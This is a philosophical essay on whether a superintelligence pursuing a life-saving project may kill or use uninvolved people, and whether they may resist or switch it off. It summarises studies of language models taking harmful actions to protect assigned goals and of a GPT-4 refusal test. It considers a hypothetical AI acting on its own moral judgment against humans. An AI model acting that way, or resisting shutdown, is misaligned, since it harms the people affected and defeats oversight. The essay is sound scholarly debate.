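The result also depends on which outcomes we test. Suppose the machine clears the site by collapsing the ground, and the fall kills the people living there. Nothing later in the plan depends on their deaths. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. So the machine intends to clear the ground but doesn't intend the deaths. This is the problem of closeness again, and we would still need something like Quinn's answer to it.

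Another difficulty is that changing one feature of a situation may change others. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. But the added sentence may have alerted it to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

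*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) controls more carefully for what the model knows. The model gets a goal, a simulated mailbox and a way to refuse. The harmful action requires identifiers that appear only in the messages, so the model can't take it without reading the facts that make it harmful. In one version, a note names this action as the only way to preserve the goal. Another version omits the note, so the model has to work this out from the same facts. The paper also reports that a model sometimes attempts the harmful action early on, then changes course and refuses, so a single attempt may not reveal a settled plan.

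We can usually make a reasonable guess about what an animal wants. With language models, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), we are often unsure of both their goals and their beliefs, so claims about their intentions are very underdetermined by the evidence. A thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), responds to this kind of uncertainty with an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1, which measures how close an agent's policy comes to achieving or avoiding a particular goal. This is more informative than a yes or no, but a machine that emptied the valley to stop people interfering and one that emptied it to get their fields could both score close to 1 for the goal of emptying it.

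## When could a moral project justify either, and may the victims resist?

Whether the superintelligence may carry out its plan depends on whether any of the people it would remove or use are liable to the harm and, for those who aren't, on whether the project does enough good to override their rights. We can't settle this just by knowing which steps would remove people and which would use them.

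### Who in the valley could be liable?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of what makes someone liable to defensive harm. On the culpability account, people are liable only if they are to blame for threatening harm to someone who isn't liable to it. The responsibility account doesn't require blame. A careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control isn't to blame for endangering a pedestrian, but McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose to drive and knew that driving carries some risk. On Judith Thomson's causal account, people can be liable without doing anything, if they will violate another person's right not to be harmed unless stopped. Thomson thinks even the man falling down the well will violate this right.

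In the valley, the people most likely to be liable are the guards who won't let the machine start the works. Suppose they know that the works would harm nobody and that a million people will otherwise die, but they refuse because they enjoy power over the machine. They are like someone who maliciously blocks the only way out of a burning building, and all three accounts can treat them as liable. It is less clear how much harm they are liable to, since they are preventing a rescue rather than killing anyone. The encyclopedia leaves open a similar question about an attacker who will stop a woman from saving someone's life by breaking her finger.

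If the guards are liable to be killed, their number matters much less. Many people think that someone may kill a whole gang of murderous attackers to save one innocent life. So the machine might be justified in killing a thousand malicious guards to save a few hundred people, though it would have to save far more if the guards were innocent.

Real guards would probably have better motives. They might believe, on good evidence, that the works are dangerous or that the machine is lying. In one of McMahan's cases, a woman reasonably mistakes a stranded motorist for his identical twin, an escaped murderer, and takes aim at him. She isn't liable on the culpability account, because she isn't to blame, but she is liable on the responsibility account, because she gambled with someone else's life. Critics reply that gambles are normally optional. If, on her evidence, she must shoot to protect her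 child, it seems unfair that she should lose her rights by doing so. Guards who think they are protecting their families could raise the same objection.

Quong's account might also protect them. He thinks people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights, and these guards are wrong about the facts, not about anyone's rights. David Clark objects that mistakes about whom one endangers seem to matter too. The disagreement matters here because people who can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning will often oppose it in good faith.

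The people who live on the site haven't threatened anyone, so they aren't liable on the culpability or responsibility account. Thomson agrees that one may not kill people like them, but Frowe argues that Thomson's theory can't explain why. An innocent person who blocks an escape route plays the same causal role as a malicious one. If only that role matters, either both are liable or neither is.

A better explanation is that being in the way of a good plan is wrong only when someone has a duty to move and doesn't. Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, points out that people can lose rights through no fault of their own. His examples include an unconscious person who blocks an emergency exit and so loses the right not to be manhandled. That seems correct, but dragging him aside does him little harm. If the machine could move everyone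 in the valley to good homes elsewhere, they might have no right to stop it. It doesn't follow that the machine may kill them if it has nowhere to move them.

Suppose the machine offers them good homes, and some refuse to go. They didn't create the danger to the million, so the usual accounts don't clearly apply. In the encyclopedia's River case, Sally could easily pull Jimmy out of a river but doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Jimmy can knock her in with a rock and use her body to drag himself out, but piranhas will then eat one of her fingers. She had no duty to give up a finger to save him, but Fabre agrees with Tadros that refusing an easy rescue can make someone liable to a greater harm. Adil Haque thinks she is liable only to the burden she originally had a duty to bear.

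Even on the harsher view, people who refuse to leave might be liable to rough handling and perhaps some injury. But they are plausibly not liable to be killed, just as people who refuse to give a month's work are not.

A superintelligence might also want to remove people who have done nothing yet but could resist it later. They are not to blame for anything or responsible for any threat. Even the causal account, which is the least protective, applies only to people who will violate someone's rights, whether or not they are at fault, and not to people who only might. A machine that could predict behaviour almost perfectly would blur this difference, but that seems a better reason to distrust the account than to accept the killings.

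People who have already joined a plot are harder to classify. In a case based on Saba Bazargan's work, a lookout falls asleep during a bank robbery that would have gone ahead without him. Bazargan thinks the lookout can still be liable to be harmed to save a witness from the gang, because he joined in. The same could be true of a sleeping conspirator in the valley, but only if the conspiracy were wrong.

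| People in the valley | Culpability account | Responsibility account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards who block the works out of malice | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Guards who reasonably but wrongly fear the works | Not liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| People who live on the site | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable, according to Thomson |
| People who refuse to move when it would cost them little | Perhaps, to limited harm | Perhaps, to limited harm | Probably not liable |
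| People who might resist later | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if they will in fact violate someone's rights |

Even the malicious guards keep some protection. On one common view, people are liable to no more harm than it takes to stop the threat they pose, and a superintelligence that could put the guards to sleep would rarely need to kill them. It probably couldn't avoid this limit by equipping itself only with lethal weapons, just as a man who destroys his own stun gun and then shoots his attacker doesn't seem to have killed out of necessity.

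McMahan has suggested that people can be liable to a greater harm when it stops them from posing a threat than when it involves using them. If so, the machine could justifiably kill a malicious guard to reach the controls, but not to get tissue from his body.

### How large would the good have to be?

Most people in the valley aren't liable to be killed, so the machine would need a lesser-evil justification for killing them. Kamm (2024) asks whether we may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town with few people, even if we may not kill people in some other way to save the city. Most people accept diverting a trolley to save five but not pushing someone in front of it. This suggests that the way an agent causes harm can raise the amount of good needed to justify it, but doesn't show by how much.

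The valley project saves a thousand people for each one it kills. The invented standards require ten lives saved for each person removed and fifty for each person used, so the machine could justify both clearing the site and working people to death. The ranking would change the verdict only if the project saved at least 10,000 people but fewer than 50,000.

Suppose instead that a project would kill all eight billion people now alive and lead to 10^20 happy lives, a number that is also invented. That is 12.5 billion happy lives for each person killed, far above both standards and far above a million to one, a ratio at which Tadros accepts killing someone as a means. If the project had only a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the expected number would be 12.5 lives for each person killed, which is enough to justify removal but not use. With stakes this large, the ranking matters only when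 the chance of success falls within a narrow range.

A rule that gives way like this is a threshold constraint. Rawling's *Deontology* explains that such a constraint forbids a kind of act only up to a certain point. An absolute constraint on using people would forbid the forced labour whether the project saved a million people or 10^20. Cook, in a thesis defending thresholds, notes that absolutists must let a catastrophe happen even if breaking the constraint is the only way to prevent it. But it is hard to see why a threshold should fall at fifty lives rather than forty-nine.

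An absolute constraint that only prohibited using people would protect them very little, as would the ban on using human bodies. If enough was at stake, the machine could still kill everyone to clear the ground they lived on. A constraint on all intended killing of innocent people would prevent that, but it would not stop the machine from causing a flood that killed them as a side effect.

There may be a better reason to reject the calculation. McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* describes a lesser-evil justification as applying when killing some innocent people is the only way to avert a much greater harm to a larger number of innocent people. The million people who need the works face such a harm, but the 10^20 people don't, because, like the minds that hedonium would support, they will never exist if the machine does nothing.

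In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses what he calls the Stakes Principle, which includes the view that very high stakes tend to outweigh constraints on harming people. He writes that most of us accept the principle, but he argues that it is false, drawing on the non-identity problem, a puzzle about choices that affect which people will exist. He describes a view on which the best option is often the one that is best for the far future, but we need not be obliged to choose it.

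Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill do think we are often obliged to choose it. But as Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term*, they limit this claim to decisions in which "there are no serious side-constraints", so it doesn't cover killing eight billion people. If creating new people can't justify killing existing ones, that protects everyone now alive much better than raising the standard from ten lives to fifty would. But this protection doesn't apply when the project would save people who already exist.

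### If only the outcome matters

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they don't think it matters in itself whether an agent uses people or removes them. Rawling explains that, on this view, you may have to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to stop other people from killing more. In all five valley cases, the same thousand people die and the same million live. A superintelligence that accepted this morality would have no reason to prefer one case to another, unless it could get the same result with less harm, for example by finding carbon elsewhere. If nothing else were at stake, saving 1,001 people would be enough to justify killing the thousand.

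For practical reasons, the machine might still avoid using people. Forced workers can sabotage what they build, and other people might fear a machine that harvested bodies more than one that cleared land. But these reasons would weaken as the machine came to depend less on people and had less to fear from them.

Some consequentialists assess rules or character traits instead of single acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, they think this avoids approving the killing of innocent people for the sake of a better outcome. A strict rule against such killing makes sense for humans, who often misjudge consequences and favour themselves. The best rule for a superintelligence might be different if it rarely did either.

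In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro imagines a consequentialist AI that sacrifices many human test subjects to maximise expected value. It could follow its moral theory perfectly and still be unsafe. D'Alessandro thinks that an AI governed by standard versions of deontology, which limit what one may do for a good result, need not be especially safe either.

### May people fight back against a justified attacker?

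Even if the project is justified as the lesser evil, the thousand people still have a right not to be killed, so it isn't obvious that they have to accept their deaths.

McMahan discusses this question using the case of a bomber crew. Five airmen fighting a just war are about to bomb a military target. Destroying it will save a hundred civilians whom enemy soldiers would otherwise kill, but the explosion will also throw debris across the border and kill the five residents of a neutral village. Everyone involved knows this. The villagers have an anti-aircraft gun and can shoot the plane down before it drops its bomb.

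Most people McMahan has asked think the villagers may shoot. He once defended this view but now thinks shooting is probably wrong, though he doesn't regard his arguments as decisive. Shooting would prevent the rescue of the hundred civilians and would kill the crew.

To consider the first separately, McMahan imagines that the villagers can harmlessly jam the plane's bomb doors. He thinks they may do this, because preventing a rescue is less serious than killing. Similarly, you may kill a surgeon who is trying to murder you, even if two patients will die tomorrow because only that surgeon could have saved them. But he accepts that if the bombing would save enough people, the villagers must not jam the doors.

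The main objection to shooting is therefore that it would kill the crew. Steinhoff thinks the crew are liable, because they could turn back and have forced the villagers to choose between their own lives and the crew's. He thinks the crew may still defend themselves because their mission is justified, so both sides may fight. McMahan replies that if the crew were liable, strangers would also be permitted to shoot them down, and so would the enemy soldiers whose crimes made the bombing necessary.

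McMahan adds a version in which the enemy soldiers repent and can ensure that the hundred civilians survive. They can shoot down the plane to save the villagers, or let the crew complete the mission. He thinks they shouldn't shoot, which would be surprising if the crew were liable. This version is less clear than he suggests, because the soldiers' repentance may have made the bombing unnecessary, in which case the facts would no longer justify it.

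The villagers might instead claim a permission to give their own lives extra weight. McMahan objects that this would also allow the fugitive to shake the hiker off the bridge. Killing as a side effect is also easier to justify than killing deliberately, so a permission strong enough to justify deliberately killing five airmen should let the villagers jam the doors in a way that kills six bystanders as a side effect, which few people would accept.

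Tadros also denies that the villagers may fight. Steinhoff (2014), in *Why We Shouldn't Reject Conflicts*, reports two of Tadros's arguments. One is that moral principles must ultimately be justifiable from a neutral point of view, so neither side may favour itself. The other is that letting people settle conflicts by force unfairly favours the strong. Steinhoff answers that nobody is stronger in every kind of fight, and that Tadros himself allows the faster of two people to outrun a bear and leave the slower one to it.

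Steinhoff's more interesting reply develops his charge that a man who must stand still and die is serving someone else's end after all. A father is about to set off an explosion that will save a stranger from a bear but also crush his son's arm. He can't see his son and would stop if he did. Surely the son may wave to stop him, even though the stranger will then die. Steinhoff thinks the villagers may fight for the same reason. This is a good argument for letting them jam the bomb doors, but a weaker one for letting them shoot, because the son's waving harms no one except by preventing a rescue.

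Frowe takes the strictest position. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), she defends a duty to act on lesser-evil justifications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she concludes from this duty that the workman on the side track may not stop the engineer, even by harmless means, because morality can't both require the engineer to divert the trolley and permit someone else to prevent it.

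McMahan mentions a real land dispute that is closer to the site case. The Soviet Union wanted Finnish territory to protect Leningrad, offered a larger area in exchange, and attacked when Finland refused. More than a million civilians later died in the German siege of the city. McMahan asks us to suppose that the Soviet need was great enough to justify the attack as the lesser evil. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union thought that the Finns were right to fight. Many of them presumably doubted that the attack was justified, so their support for Finland is limited evidence about whether victims may resist a justified attacker.

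### Switching off the machine

McMahan's main reason against shooting may not apply if the attacker is a machine. The airmen are people with a right not to be killed, but it isn't clear that a superintelligence has such a right. If it doesn't, switching it off is like jamming the bomb doors, and the only question is how many people will die as a result. The bombing would save twenty people for each villager it killed, whereas the valley project would save a thousand for each inhabitant. McMahan doesn't say how many deaths would make resistance wrong, so it's unclear whether his view allows the inhabitants to stop the works. He thinks disinterested outsiders aren't permitted to jam the doors, which suggests that a distant government would need a better reason than the inhabitants would to switch the machine off.

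McMahan's case also assumes that everyone knows the bombing is justified. People facing a superintelligence would rarely know this. D'Alessandro lists four things they would have to be confident about:

- the moral principles that its designers chose are correct;
- the training reliably gave it those principles;
- it applies them correctly; and
- when it can't apply them directly, its approximations are good.

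Someone who was 90% sure of each, and treated them as independent, would be only about 66% sure of all four. D'Alessandro thinks that if an AI threatened us with extinction, it would be at least as reasonable to doubt its morality as to doubt our own. Switching off a machine is also usually reversible, unlike extinction. In the valley, a million people could die because of a delay, so the inhabitants can't appeal to reversibility as easily.

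Even certainty that a moral project is right might not oblige its victims to accept it. D'Alessandro cites Bernard Williams's story of wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams thought we would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity. That loyalty could justify resisting an AI that wanted to replace everyone with hedonium. It gives the valley's inhabitants less support, because the million people who need the works are human too.

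### Does the kind of harm affect how hard people may resist?

The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this question using two cases based on Quong's. In Negligent Side-Effect, Anthony carelessly sends rocks falling towards Violet while hiking. In Negligent Useful, Anish carelessly and wrongly concludes that Vania has pushed a boulder at an innocent person, and he shoves her in front of it. Both women face the same amount of harm, but Anish is using Vania. If using someone is a more serious wrong, perhaps Vania may use more force against Anish than Violet may use against Anthony. If we think they may use equal force, we have some reason to deny that the way an attacker causes harm affects what the attacker is liable to.

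To compare use with removal, suppose Anders makes the same careless mistake about a boulder and shoves Vera off a narrow path because she is blocking his way to the person he thinks is in danger. Vera faces the same harm as Vania. It would be strange to say that Vania may break her attacker's arm to stop him, but that Vera may break only Anders's wrist. If there is a difference in how much force each may use, it seems small.

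It would also rarely matter when people's lives are at stake, since someone may kill a culpable attacker to avoid being murdered. If the superintelligence's project were unjustified, the thousand people in the valley would be permitted to destroy the machine, whether it meant to use them or remove them. A graver wrong might still affect how much harm they may cause to other people in the process.

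A better reason to think the forced workers have a stronger case for resisting is that, if they put down their tools, they only fail to save the million. That is permissible unless they have a duty to give up their lives. The people below the works can resist only by interfering with a rescue that doesn't need them. McMahan allows some interference of this kind, but Frowe doesn't.

The resisters also have to consider whom they use or remove. In another of McMahan's variants, the bomb has already gone off and the villagers can take control of the plane and fly it into the debris, using the crew as a shield. He thinks this is impermissible if the crew aren't liable. He is unsure whether the villagers may deflect the debris towards the plane, killing the crew as a side effect. In the valley, people might have a good case for switching off the machine but not for taking its human engineers hostage.

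### Who should compensate the victims?

Steinhoff argues that the bomber crew are liable by considering who could demand compensation. If the crew kill the villagers, the villagers' relatives can reasonably demand compensation from the crew or their government. If the villagers shoot down the plane, a similar demand from the crew's relatives would seem outrageous. Frowe accepted this difference but attributed it to the government's decision to sacrifice the villagers for a greater good. Steinhoff replies that if the government made this decision and then called off the attack, it would owe the villagers nothing. He concludes that it owes them compensation for the harm itself.

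But people can have a claim to compensation for a harm without being allowed to prevent it by force. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the authorities demolish people's houses to build a road. They owe the homeowners compensation, but it doesn't follow that the homeowners may fight off the demolition crew.

McMahan also doubts that a justified rescuer should always be the one to pay. In his example, a passer-by finds a man in a diabetic coma, breaks into an empty house across the street and takes insulin to save him. The law would make the passer-by compensate the owner. McMahan thinks that the diabetic should pay, since he benefits, and that ideally everyone would share the cost through a common fund. He makes exceptions for rescuers whose own wrongdoing created the emergency, and for those with a special duty to bear the costs of what they do.

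By this reasoning, the million people whom the works save should compensate the families of the thousand. That may seem hard on people who never asked the machine to kill for them, but they would be much better off than if they had died. The machine should pay instead if it had wrongfully caused the danger, or if its designers had given it a duty to cover the costs of its projects. McMahan worries that making rescuers pay would discourage them from helping, but a wealthy superintelligence could easily afford it, and having to pay might give it a reason to look for a less harmful plan. Payment can do little for the thousand people the machine kills, however, and if a project killed all eight billion of us, no families would be left to compensate.
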